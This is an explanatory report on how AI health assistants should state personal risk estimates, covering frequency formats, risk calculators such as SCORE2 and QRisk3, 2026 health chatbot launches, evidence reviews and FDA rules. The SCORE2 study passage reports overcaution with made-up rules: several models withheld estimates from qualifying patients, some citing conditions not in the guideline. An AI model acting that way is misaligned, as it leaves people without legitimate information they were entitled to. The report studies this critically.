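# How AI assistants should convey personal risk estimates to lay users

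## What a personal risk estimate is and who now gives one

A personal risk estimate is the probability that a stated event will happen to people like a given person within a stated time. Doctors use such estimates to judge whether a preventive drug is worth taking, and insurers use them to set premiums. Since January 2026, several technology companies have also offered AI products for health questions, some of which draw on a person's own medical records. Researchers have spent decades testing which ways of stating a probability people understand and which mislead them. Much of that work is meant for decision aids, which are tools that set out options with their benefits and harms so that a person can choose.

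If a 55-year-old asks an assistant, "What is my chance of a heart attack?", the reply "12%" would be close to useless, even if it were soundly calculated. A complete reply would be "Of 100 people of your age and sex with similar blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking history, about 12 will have a heart attack in the next 10 years." This reply includes an event (a heart attack), a time span (10 years), a number (12 in 100) and a reference class, meaning the group of people whose outcomes the estimate is based on.

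People fill in the details that a risk estimate leaves out. The 2021 guidance *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, describes a patient whose doctor mentions a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem on the antidepressant fluoxetine. She may expect a problem in 30% of her sexual encounters, but the figure means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients who take the drug will have one. People also tend to overlook the time period, so the same hazard looks bigger over a longer period, and cancer looks like the greater threat when its lifetime risk is shown beside a 10-year heart risk. A risk of 12 in 100 over ten years, spread evenly, is 1.2 in 100 a year. The event also needs to be stated precisely, since "heart attack or stroke" gives a higher number than "heart attack" alone.

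As an illustration, a daily drug might lower this person's 10-year risk of a heart attack from 12 in 100 to 9 in 100. The 12 in 100 is the baseline risk, the chance of a heart attack if the person does nothing new. The absolute risk reduction is the fall in percentage points, 12 − 9 = 3. The relative risk reduction is that fall as a share of the baseline risk, 3 ÷ 12 = 25%. Someone told only that the drug "cuts your risk by a quarter" cannot work out the 3 points without knowing the baseline. If 100 patients like this one take the drug for ten years and it causes no heart attacks of its own, 9 still have a heart attack, 3 avoid one because of the drug, and 88 would have avoided one without it.

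A few more terms cover the ways of expressing these figures and the tools that produce them. The examples are again illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple frequency | A count out of a fixed group | 12 in 100 |
| Verbal probability term | A word in place of a number | "Your risk is moderate" |
| Icon array | A grid of figures, usually 100, with those affected marked | 100 small figures, 12 of them shaded |
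| Gain-loss framing | Stating the same odds by the good outcome or the bad one | "88 in 100 have no heart attack" or "12 in 100 have one" |
| Natural frequencies | Nested counts from one group | Of 1,000 people 10 have the disease, and 9 of those 10 test positive |
| Risk calculator | A published, validated formula that turns personal data into a risk estimate | Age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol go in, and 12 in 100 comes out |
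| Calibration | Agreement between stated chances, in numbers or words, and the true frequencies or magnitudes | Among everyone with an estimate of 12 in 100, about 12% do have a heart attack within 10 years |
| Minimal-change advice (in research, a "counterfactual explanation") | Telling a person the smallest change that would move a prediction across a line | "Lower your blood pressure by 6 points and you fall below 10 in 100" |

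Writers differ most in how they use the term "natural frequencies". Many apply it to any count such as 12 in 100. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, reserve it for nested counts from a single pool of patients, the kind people need to work out what a test result means. They argue that the looser usage makes the evidence on frequencies look more contradictory than it is.

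### Why a "personal" risk is still a fact about a group

Researchers estimate risk by following thousands of people, recording characteristics such as age and blood pressure at the start, and counting the heart attacks. They can't observe a probability in an individual, because ten years from now the 55-year-old will either have had a heart attack or not. Bonner and colleagues argue that because a person has only one life, a frequency has no coherent meaning when applied to that person alone, so the estimate expresses confidence rather than an objective fact about them.

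A single outcome therefore can't confirm or refute the estimate. If the 55-year-old has a heart attack next spring, 12 in 100 may still have been right. The only test is calibration, which requires outcomes from many people with the same estimate. Likewise, no one can say whether this patient would be among the 3 who avoid a heart attack because of the drug, the 9 who have one despite taking it, or the 88 who would not have had one anyway.

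A personal risk estimate is a rate for a group of similar people, narrower than the whole population. A 55-year-old man who smokes belongs to the groups of all 55-year-olds, 55-year-old men and 55-year-old male smokers, and each group has its own heart attack rate. When he mentions that he smokes, his estimate changes although his body has not. Two calculators that use different factors or populations can therefore give one person different numbers, even if neither makes an arithmetic error. *Current Challenges When Using Numbers in Patient Decision Aids* (Trevena, Bonner and colleagues, 2021), the companion paper to the 2021 guidance, cites a systematic review in which online heart-risk calculators returned different results for the same clinical data. It also leaves open whether people need the added precision of a personalised figure to decide well. That doubt seems fair in some cases.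 If a drug is cheap and harmless, for example, risks of 11 in 100 and 13 in 100 may well lead to the same choice.

An assistant that replies "you have a 12% chance" doesn't tell the user that the number describes a group of people who share certain features with them. If it instead says "of 100 people like you, about 12" and lists those features, the user can point out a way they differ from the group, such as a family history that nobody asked about.

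### How assistants came to answer the question

Until recently, people who wanted a risk estimate from an AI assistant had to type in the relevant facts themselves, and few know figures such as their cholesterol level. Products introduced in early 2026 aimed to fill that gap. On 7 January, OpenAI presented a dedicated part of ChatGPT that brings a user's health information together with the model (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary for American family physicians, notes that the feature invites people to upload medical records and health app data and offers personalised recommendations. On 23 July, OpenAI announced that it was launching the feature to US users aged 18 and over on the web and iOS.

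Rivals launched their own products within weeks. According to IAPP's *The health AI agent rush*, Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare on 11 January, Amazon opened its Health AI to members of its One Medical clinics on 22 January and widened access in March, Microsoft launched Copilot Health on 12 March, and Perplexity launched Perplexity Health on 19 March. Some of these products also receive lab results directly. For example, customers of the testing company Function can send their results straight to Perplexity Health, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon, Perplexity and OpenAI Compete to Own the First Click in Healthcare*.

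To give a good estimate, an assistant must have the data, notice what is missing from it, and use a sound calculator. Lin describes an experiment in which 1,298 British adults received detailed medical scenarios and used either one of three chatbots or a source of their own choosing. The chatbots identified 95% of the conditions when given the full text of the scenarios, but only 34% when participants described the scenarios in conversation, partly because people left out facts that mattered. The task was diagnosis, and AI models have improved a good deal since, but leaving out such facts in a question about heart risk would also put the person in the wrong reference class.

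More than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health or wellness every week, according to OpenAI's own analysis of de-identified conversations, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). Independent polls cover only the United States, where use has grown quickly. In 2024, 17% of adults told KFF, a health policy research and polling organisation, that they used chatbots at least once a month for health information and advice. By June 2026, 29% did (KFF, 2026). Some of that rise follows the spread of chatbots in general. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults had used one, up from 33% in 2024.

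Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, in which 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter used them to look for the cause of symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Nearly all of these users found the information at least somewhat helpful, but that is weak evidence that it was accurate. They were more divided about sharing the personal data that an estimate depends on: 29% were extremely or very comfortable doing so, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. PYMNTS reports much higher health use, by three in five US adults within three months. Pew's 34% is close to the 32% for the past year in KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026),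 so about a third looks like the safer figure.

None of Pew's eight reasons was to learn one's own odds of an illness. The polls show how many people bring health questions to an assistant, but they don't show what share of those questions call for a probability, which remains a guess. Questions about money are even harder to count because these polls asked only about health. PYMNTS reports 1.6 to 1.9 million ChatGPT messages a week about health insurance, where a person has to weigh a premium against the chance of a large bill, but that figure is a poor guide to how many people ask about shares, pensions or debt.

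### Where the evidence comes from

Two bodies of work supply most of the guidance on stating health risks to lay people. The older comes from the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration, which first issued standards for decision aids in 2005. Bonner and colleagues cite a 2017 review of 105 studies with 31,043 people by Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews of medical evidence. It found that decision aids improve knowledge and leave patients feeling better informed. Nine experts from Australia, Europe and North America wrote the collaboration's 2021 update on probabilities. They agreed on ten topics, drafted them in groups of two or three, reviewed the whole together and published it as two papers, one on fundamentals and one on harder cases such as treatment effects and personalised estimates. They did not search the literature systematically, and they say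 their method did not let them assess the overall strength of evidence for each format.

The Making Numbers Meaningful project, published in 2025, searched seven databases, and four journals by hand, for studies that gave lay people the same health numbers in two or more formats and measured the effect. It found 316 papers on probabilities. Earlier reviewers had struggled to combine such studies because one might measure whether people remember a number and another whether they would take a pill, and averaging the two makes little sense. The team therefore split the 316 papers into 1,119 findings, each a combination of a reader's task, a comparison of formats and an outcome. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) gives the example of a study that compares percentages, icon arrays and bar charts on recall, on picking the best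 treatment and on treatment choice. That study would produce nine findings, because it has three pairs of formats and three outcomes for each pair.

The tasks are easy to see in the running example. Reading that the risk is 12 in 100 is a "point" task, and comparing 12 in 100 with 9 in 100 is a "difference" task. Weighing the drug's benefit against its several side effects is a "synthesis" task, with a special subtype for combining probabilities to interpret a test result. Following how the risk climbs from year to year is a "time-trend" task. As for outcomes, the team used ten sets:

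- Understanding covers finding or recalling a number, picking the larger of several, placing a number in a category, doing a computation with it, and a further comprehension measure that the team labels discrimination.
- Perception covers how big a risk feels and how effective a treatment seems.
- Intention and behaviour together form one set, and trust and preference for a format make up the last two.

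Sorting the outcomes matters because a format can do well on one and badly on another. A relative risk reduction makes a treatment seem more effective and strengthens people's intention to act, while absolute probabilities help them calculate correctly. Whether the relative figure works therefore depends on whether the aim is to persuade or to inform.

Two expert reviewers then scored each finding's credibility from 1 to 10. The team graded evidence as strong only if at least two findings agreed closely, at least one of them scored 7 or more, and none fell below the moderate band. If findings pointed in opposite directions, the team graded the evidence as insufficient, however many findings there were. For point tasks and four of the understanding outcomes, Ancker and colleagues had 218 findings from 99 papers. Most of the resulting evidence was weak or insufficient, so a good deal of familiar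 advice has little support. Only 6 of the 218 findings compared numbers with verbal probability terms, 5 concerned ways of showing uncertainty, and 1 varied the time period. An assistant that answers in text has to make all three of these choices in almost every reply about risk.

Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, checked the 35 recommendations in the 2021 papers against these findings. None of the evidence contradicted a recommendation. Support was strong for using graphics that show the part and the whole together, such as icon arrays, and for keeping the same denominator throughout. Support was also strong for avoiding verbal probability terms, relative risks and the "1 in X" form (such as 1 in 8), all of which can make people overestimate a risk or a treatment's effect. Support was weaker and less consistent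 for setting a number in context and for attaching labels such as "high" or "abnormal", which chatbots readily use. Both groups hold that no single format is best for every purpose.

This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because Zikmund-Fisher co-led the 2021 chapter, was one of the two main credibility raters for the review, and is first author of the comparison between the chapter and the review. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker acknowledge that the review reflects their biases as well as their experience, and they have published the extracted data for others to reanalyse.

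The IPDAS authors and the review team agree that interactive formats need more research, which matters for AI assistants because conversation is highly interactive. Part of the gap comes from the review's entry rules. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher note in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (2024) that the review excluded many good human-factors studies because it required head-to-head comparisons and quantitative outcomes. The team also excluded information unrelated to health, so applying these findings to an investment loss is reasoning by analogy.

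## Deciding whether there is a sound number to give

When the 55-year-old asks about a heart attack, the assistant first has to work out whether a trustworthy number exists for that person. This takes three checks, and the order matters because failing one makes the rest pointless:

1. Does a validated risk calculator exist for the event? "Validated" means that researchers have compared the formula's predictions with what later happened to real people.
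2. Does the calculator apply to this person, given their age, country and medical history?
3. Does the assistant have every input the formula needs, and are those inputs reliable?

If the answer to each question is yes, the assistant can compute the estimate. If an input is missing, it should ask for it. If the user doesn't know their cholesterol level, or no calculator covers the event, the assistant can still give the rate for a broad group, such as everyone of the same age and sex, as long as it says the figure is for that group. It should refer the user to a doctor when an existing illness puts them outside the calculator's range, because a formula based on data from healthier people will probably understate their risk. Someone with chest pain right now needs emergency care, whatever their ten-year risk.

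### Finding a calculator that applies

Several validated calculators estimate heart disease risk. Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, name the Framingham score in the United States, SCORE2 in Europe and QRisk3 in the United Kingdom. SCORE2 uses age, sex, smoking status, systolic blood pressure, total cholesterol and HDL cholesterol to estimate the 10-year risk of a first cardiovascular event. European guidelines use it for people aged 40 to 69, but place those with artery disease, diabetes, chronic kidney disease or an inherited cholesterol disorder directly in a risk category, without a SCORE2 figure.

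*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could follow these rules. A senior cardiologist wrote 30 short clinic notes about invented patients in Portuguese and translated them into English. Twenty of the patients qualified for SCORE2, and ten had a condition that ruled it out. Eleven models read each note once in each language. Their task was to extract the risk factors, decide whether SCORE2 applied, estimate the 10-year risk if it did, and classify every patient as low-to-moderate, high or very high risk. The models had to recall the formula and the detailed rules on exceptions, because the prompt included neither. Three other cardiologists set the reference answers. They initially disagreed on the category of 3 of the 30 patients and resolved this by discussion.

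Most models rarely applied SCORE2 to someone it doesn't cover. The worst, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did so in 15% of such cases. Several made the opposite mistake much more often, leaving people who qualified for SCORE2 without a sound estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld it in 55% of qualifying cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.5% and Claude Opus 4.1 in 27.5%, while four models never did. Six of the eleven models sometimes justified the refusal with a condition that isn't on the guideline's list.

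Real users seldom name the calculator they need. Two newer benchmarks, *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) and *MedCalc-Pro* (2026), therefore test models on choosing a calculator as well as running it. One question in *MedCalc-Pro* covers both a patient's stroke risk and bleeding risk, which require two separate scores.

### Getting the inputs right

The models in the SCORE2 study extracted the standard risk factors from the notes very accurately. Ferreira Santos and colleagues scored extraction on a scale that penalises both missed and invented facts, with 1 as perfect, and every model scored 0.97 to 0.99 on these factors. The models scored lower, at 0.58 to 0.82, on twelve further factors that can change a person's risk but are not in the SCORE2 formula. Family history of early heart disease was the hardest to extract, at 0.32.

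These notes were much tidier than what a lay user types, but two of them omitted smoking status, which SCORE2 needs. GPT-5 declined to classify those patients, and the scoring counted each missing classification as a wrong answer. In a conversation, the assistant could have asked whether the patient smoked.

Having more data doesn't guarantee good inputs. In January 2026, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey A. Fowler connected ChatGPT Health to ten years of Apple Watch data, with 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F. In his column, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, he reports that his doctor disagreed and put him at such low risk of a heart attack that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test. The grade rose to a D when he added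 his medical records, and it varied between F and B when he repeated the question. Claude's grades for the same data ranged from C to B-.

Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, called the analysis "baseless" and the variation "totally unacceptable". He objected to the weight ChatGPT placed on heart-rate variability, a noisy measurement. Much of the poor grade also came from the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that these estimates run 13% low on average. Fowler's resting heart rate jumped whenever he bought a new watch, which suggests the devices measured it differently. In some conversations ChatGPT lost track of his age and sex or left out his recent blood tests, even though it had access to them.

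OpenAI said it could not reproduce the swings, that ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working to make responses more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said that chatbots have inherent variation in their outputs. This test used one man's data and an early version with a waiting list, so it can't show how often such swings happen. Neither can the SCORE2 study, which ran each model only once per language.

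A more basic fault of the grades is that a letter specifies no event, time span or reference class, so no later outcome could show that an F was wrong. A validated calculator gives the same checkable number for the same inputs. All three heart calculators named above would have used Fowler's age, sex and blood tests before anything from his watch.

### Leaving the sum to software

The models in the SCORE2 study had nearly all the right facts but still often chose the wrong risk category. Ferreira Santos and colleagues measured agreement with the expert panel by weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An error of two categories counts four times as much as an error of one. The best model, GPT-4o, had a kappa of 0.69 and classified 67% of cases correctly. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, had a kappa of 0.40 and classified 42% correctly. Ten of the eleven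 models understated risk more often than they overstated it, which can lead patients to miss preventive treatment that a higher category would have triggered.

The numerical estimates were off by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points on average, and mostly too low. An error of 3 points is as large as the benefit of the heart drug in the earlier example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest average error, but that average covers only the 18 of 40 cases in which it gave a usable number. The models also gave categories that didn't match their own numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's category and number matched in only 15 of 40 answers, and even the most consistent models had a mismatch in about one answer in seven.

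The researchers then entered the risk factors that each model had extracted into a spreadsheet, which applied the published SCORE2 formula and assigned the risk category. For the 20 patients who qualified for SCORE2, agreement with the experts' reference answers had been between 0.15 and 0.61 when the models did everything themselves. With the spreadsheet, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for all eleven models. Some improvement was inevitable because the experts had also calculated carefully. But the result shows that the models had read the notes correctly and then made errors in the arithmetic or in applying the cut-offs.

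Doctors found the task hard too. Eight of them, including two cardiologists, classified the same 30 patients. Their overall agreement with the panel was 0.52, and individual doctors ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. In the paper's results table, eight models scored 0.52 or higher, although the text reports only five. With only 30 patients, the ranges of uncertainty overlap heavily, so the study can't establish that any model is better than a typical doctor. No doctor made the worst error, putting a patient two categories away from the right one, but six models did so at least once.

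A test on thirty invented patients can't show how well the approach works on real records, which are longer and messier. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the records of 255 patients at a Berlin heart centre. It covered three scores: one each for stroke and bleeding risk in people with an irregular heartbeat, and EuroSCORE II, which estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery. The table gives averages across the models and scores. Perfect agreement is again 1, but the statistic differs from the one in the SCORE2 study, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

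| Who or what produced the score | Agreement with experts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Model that looks up published papers for each input, then software does the sum | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Model that follows expert-written instructions for each input, then software does the sum | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Treating doctors, as recorded in the notes | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Most of the models were far more consistent with a simple sum than with a complex formula. The stroke score is a total of points, and the models' totals matched the components they had listed more than 97% of the time. EuroSCORE II multiplies each factor by a weight, adds the results to get a number *y*, and converts it into a probability with the formula *p* = e^*y* / (1 + e^*y*). For five of the six models, the final figure matched the model's own components in at most 15.8% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much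 better, but some of its figures still didn't match the components it had listed.

Software did the arithmetic in both middle rows of the table, so arithmetic can't explain the gap between 0.39 and 0.78, but the expert-written instructions probably do. A model that relies on the everyday meaning of "hypertension" gives a point on the bleeding score to a patient whose blood pressure is well controlled, although the score counts only a systolic pressure above 160. An assistant therefore needs the calculator's exact definitions and should use them in its questions to the user. "Is your upper blood pressure reading above 160?" will get a more useful answer than "Do you have high blood pressure?"

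The doctors' 0.31 comes from scores they wrote down during routine care, perhaps in a hurry or copied from an earlier visit, so it doesn't measure their best work. The study also covered a single hospital, and instructions tuned to its letters may work less well elsewhere.

Newer models have closed part of the gap. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports results on a benchmark of 55 medical calculators. Adding the formula to the prompt raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 52% to 82%. With tools, GPT-5.2 solved 140 of the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong when given the formula and some extra guidance. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that GPT-5.2 would reach 95–97% overall, assuming it also solves every case GLM-4.6V got right.

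The same audit found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators. In one, a misspelt variable name gave every patient with liver disease zero points for that condition. Using software for the calculation only helps if someone has checked the software against the original publication.

Imrie and colleagues built an assistant on this principle. They connected GPT-4 to QRisk3, to the paper that describes it and to the UK's clinical guidelines, then posed 127 questions a doctor might ask, including how changing an input would affect the estimate. The connected system answered 126 correctly, and GPT-4 alone answered 56. The comparison slightly favors the connected system, because 30 of the questions required running a calculator that GPT-4 alone didn't have. On the other 97, the connected system answered 96 correctly and GPT-4 alone answered 56. When asked which inputs QRisk3 uses,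 GPT-4 alone left out at least one in all ten attempts and invented at least one in nine of them. The connected system also showed the user which tool it had run and with what inputs. That would help a lay user, who may not know whether a formula is right but can spot a wrong age or an old blood pressure reading.

### Why two valid calculators can disagree

QRisk3 has 21 inputs and SCORE2 has six, so they place the same person in different reference classes and can give very different figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8 in 100 people with a certain set of SCORE2 values have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Of every 100 people in that group, 20 have a medical condition that only QRisk3 includes, and their risk is 16 in 100, while the risk for the other 80 is 6 in 100. The overall rate is still 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 6 = 8 in 100. SCORE2 would give someone with the condition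 a risk of 8 in 100 and QRisk3 would give 16 in 100, and both calculators would be perfectly calibrated. The average of the two, 12 in 100, is not the rate for any of these groups.

The estimate also depends on where the person lives. Ferreira Santos and colleagues used the version of SCORE2 for moderate-risk European countries, which suits Portugal. The version for another region would give a different number for the same six values. Calculators also have different age limits. England's guideline body, NICE, recommends QRisk3 for people aged 25 to 84 without cardiovascular disease, so a 35-year-old can get a QRisk3 figure but is too young for SCORE2.

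Formulas also change. Krohn-Grimberghe found that models sometimes recalled a different version of a formula from the one the benchmark expected, such as the 2009 kidney function equation instead of the 2021 one. NICE moved from QRISK2 to QRISK3 in May 2023, so a model whose training data ended that April would recommend the old one.

By default, the assistant should use the calculator that guidelines recommend where the user lives, and give its name and version in the reply. It should use the same one when the user returns a year later. Otherwise a fall in risk from 12 to 9 in 100 might come from a change of formula, and the user could mistake it for an improvement in their health.

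### What medical-device rules say

In the United States, software that gives patients a risk estimate probably counts as a medical device, but that doesn't mean anyone has checked it. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reissued on 29 January, software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Software that offers recommendations to health professionals can fall outside the device rules if it meets four conditions, one of which is that the professional must be able to review the basis for the recommendation independently.

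In an example from the guidance that is close to the one in this report, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that uses a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and blood test results to predict future cardiovascular events for a professional to consider. The FDA still oversees the same software if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The example doesn't cover software that gives the longer-term prediction directly to the patient.

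For patient tools, the FDA says it will follow its existing policies, some of which waive enforcement. In *Does Device Software Functions (DSF) and Mobile Medical Applications (MMA) Guidance Apply*, for example, the agency says it does not intend to enforce the rules on software that coaches people with conditions such as heart disease without suggesting specific treatments. A risk estimate of "12 in 100" alone might fit that description, but adding "so consider a statin" looks much more like suggesting a treatment. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists consumer-facing tools and AI among the subjects that the January revision left out.

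Much then depends on what a company intends its product to do. OpenAI states that its health feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that the FDA can also infer intent from a product's design and how people use it, and should therefore regulate ChatGPT Health. Their reading of the law is plausible, but the FDA has shown little interest in acting on it. Its commissioner said in January that the agency's job was to "get out of the way as a regulator", but drew a line at AI that makes medical or clinical claims without review.

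The FDA has since begun to consider rules for devices that use generative AI. It published a discussion paper and invited comments until 19 October 2026. The FDA describes a possible approach that borrows from how doctors train and qualify, in which developers would test a device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use before it reached patients.

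## Stating one probability in words, numbers and pictures

Once a calculator has produced an estimate of 12 in 100, the assistant could tell the 55-year-old that the risk is "moderate", "12%", "12 in 100" or "about 1 in 8", or it could show 100 small figures with 12 shaded. People react differently to these versions. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) collected 466 findings on those reactions from 161 articles in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, part of the Making Numbers Meaningful project.

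The project's grades reflect how well credible findings agree, so an effect with "strong" evidence behind it may still be small.

### Words that readers turn into the wrong numbers

Drug labels in the European Union give five words a fixed meaning:

| Word on the label | Chance of the side effect | People affected out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | More than 1 in 10 | More than 1,000 |
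| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Very rare | Up to 1 in 10,000 | Up to 1 |

Patients read these words very differently. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies of how patients interpret them. According to a Canadian Medical Association summary, patients on average took "rare" to mean 10% and "common" to mean 59%. The first figure is at least 100 times the label's definition of "rare", and the second is about six times the top of its "common" band. Averages can exaggerate the problem, because a few answers of 50% for "rare" raise the figure even if most people answer 1% or 2%.

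Direct comparisons of the label words with the numbers they stand for support the same conclusion, however. Ancker and colleagues list twelve highly credible findings from such experiments, and in all twelve the word made the side effect seem more likely, more worrying or both.

In one experiment in the review, verbal terms made small risks seem larger and large risks seem smaller. People also disagree about what a word means. In *Words and numbers* (2024), Fallon, Bargary and colleagues asked 203 medical and journalism students in Ireland to place phrases on a scale from 0 (definitely will not happen) to 10 (definitely will). The students were training for jobs that involve explaining health risks. The median for "there is a chance" was 5, or even odds, but a quarter of the medical students chose 3 or lower. For "probably", a quarter of the journalism students chose 5 or lower and another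 quarter chose 8 or higher. The scale had no values between 0 and 1, so the study can't show how the students would read "rare".

The experiment in *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* compared words alone with words plus numbers. People who saw only words gave higher and less accurate risk estimates, especially for unlikely side effects. Format had a large effect, explaining 36% of the variation in their estimates that the other factors in the design left unexplained, and 34% of the variation in accuracy.

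The experiment also compared generic risks with risks tailored to the person. With words alone, people judged tailored risks less accurately than generic ones. Adding numbers removed this gap, but tailoring still didn't help, though the researchers had expected it to. This suggests that a personal tone won't make up for a missing number in an assistant's answer.

Words are also too coarse to show how much a risk changes. On the label scale, a drug that lowers a risk from 12 in 100 to 9 in 100 moves it from "very common" to "common". A drug that lowers it from 9 in 100 to 2 in 100 has more than twice the benefit, but the word stays "common".

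These misreadings also affect decisions. In eight of ten findings, words changed people's intentions more than numbers did. For example, people were less willing to take a drug when its side effects were described as "rare" than when they were described as affecting 0.1% of patients. Several of those experiments used the words that European drug labels use for small risks, so the result may not hold for a risk as large as 12 in 100.

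When people are given a risk only in words, they still estimate the number, and their estimate is usually worse than if they had been given it. Most people also seem to want the number. In eight of thirteen findings, people preferred numbers, with or without words, to words alone, and they preferred words in only two. There is still a case for words, because many people find numbers hard, and the CMA summary suggests that patients will probably misinterpret numbers too. Bonner and colleagues suggest that a plain category such as "high risk" might sometimes work better as a signal to act, though they say this still needs evidence.

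Recent advice to doctors is consistent with this evidence. *Communicating Numeric Risk Information to Patients* (Peters, Han and Lee, 2025) advises clinicians to use numbers, not only words, to reduce the mental effort they ask of patients, and to explain what a number means for the decision. *How to better communicate medical numbers* (Schwitzer, 2025) quotes the conclusion of a 2025 JAMA paper, which recommends numbers instead of terms such as "rare", "common" or "unlikely".

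Even people who pass on this advice can make mistakes. *5 ways to help patients understand risk* (Medical Economics, 2025), a trade magazine's account of the advice from Peters, Han and Lee, includes the tip "Stop saying 'rare.' Say '2 in 100.'" On the European scale, a risk of 2 in 100 is "common" and is twenty times the upper limit for "rare".

### Percentages or counts out of 100

Whether a percentage or a count works better depends on what the reader has to do with the number. Popular guides often tell writers to replace percentages with counts, but the evidence for counts is much more mixed than this advice implies. Becker Medical Library's *Health numeracy*, for example, recommends "1 in 5 adults" over "20% of adults" on the grounds that readers should never have to calculate, though "20% of adults" takes no calculation either.

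| Reader's task | Evidence | Better format |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how big one risk is | Five comparisons found no difference (Ancker and colleagues) | Either |
| Find or remember the number | Two findings favor percentages, one favors counts and one shows no difference (Ancker and colleagues) | Either |
| Calculate with the number | Three findings favor percentages, five show no difference and one favors counts with a shared denominator (Ancker and colleagues) | Percentages, if there is any difference |
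| Compare two or more risks | A single number such as 2% is easier to compare than a pair such as 2 in 100 (Bonner and colleagues) | Percentages |
| Understand a risk below 1% | Some people find 0.1% harder than 1 in 1,000 (Bonner and colleagues) | Counts |

Bonner and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with figures such as 0.1% because of the decimal point, not because they fail to grasp the risk. They also cite some experiments in which counts seemed larger than the equivalent percentages, mainly to people with weaker number skills. The five comparisons in the first row don't show that pattern, so the effect is probably small or limited to certain readers. An older review, *Evidence based risk communication* (Zipkin, Umscheid and Keating, 2014), also found the comparison between counts and percentages inconclusive.

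Enthusiasm for counts probably comes from research on medical tests, where nested counts help people work out what a positive result means. A single probability such as 12 in 100 involves no nested counts, so that benefit doesn't carry over.

The wording around the number may matter more than whether the number is a percentage or a count. Bonner and colleagues consider "Every year, 10% of people with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" as clear as the same sentence with "10 in 100". They object to "The annual chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't name the group. A count has a practical advantage, since anyone who writes "12 in 100" has to say 100 of what. That is a reason to make counts the default for a single estimate, although "12% of people like you" would work as well. Giving both formats seems to add nothing.

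### Why "1 in 8" makes a risk look bigger

"1 in X" is the only numerical format with strong evidence against it. Ancker and colleagues found 22 comparisons of "1 in X" with percentages, counts out of 100 or similar formats. In 16, "1 in X" made the risk seem larger or more worrying, at least under some conditions, and in the other six it made no difference. Bonner and colleagues describe the effect as small but consistent, and no more common among people with weak number skills. The format may also change behavior, since it had a stronger influence on people's intentions in two of three findings.

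One plausible explanation is that "1 in 8" draws attention to the one person who has the heart attack and away from the seven who don't. This fits some of the evidence. When researchers added a picture of the whole group to a "1 in X" figure, the risk tended to seem smaller, and the gap between "1 in X" and counts out of 100 narrowed. Wording also mattered in one experiment, where people judged a risk to be larger when it was written as "1:X" than as "one in every X".

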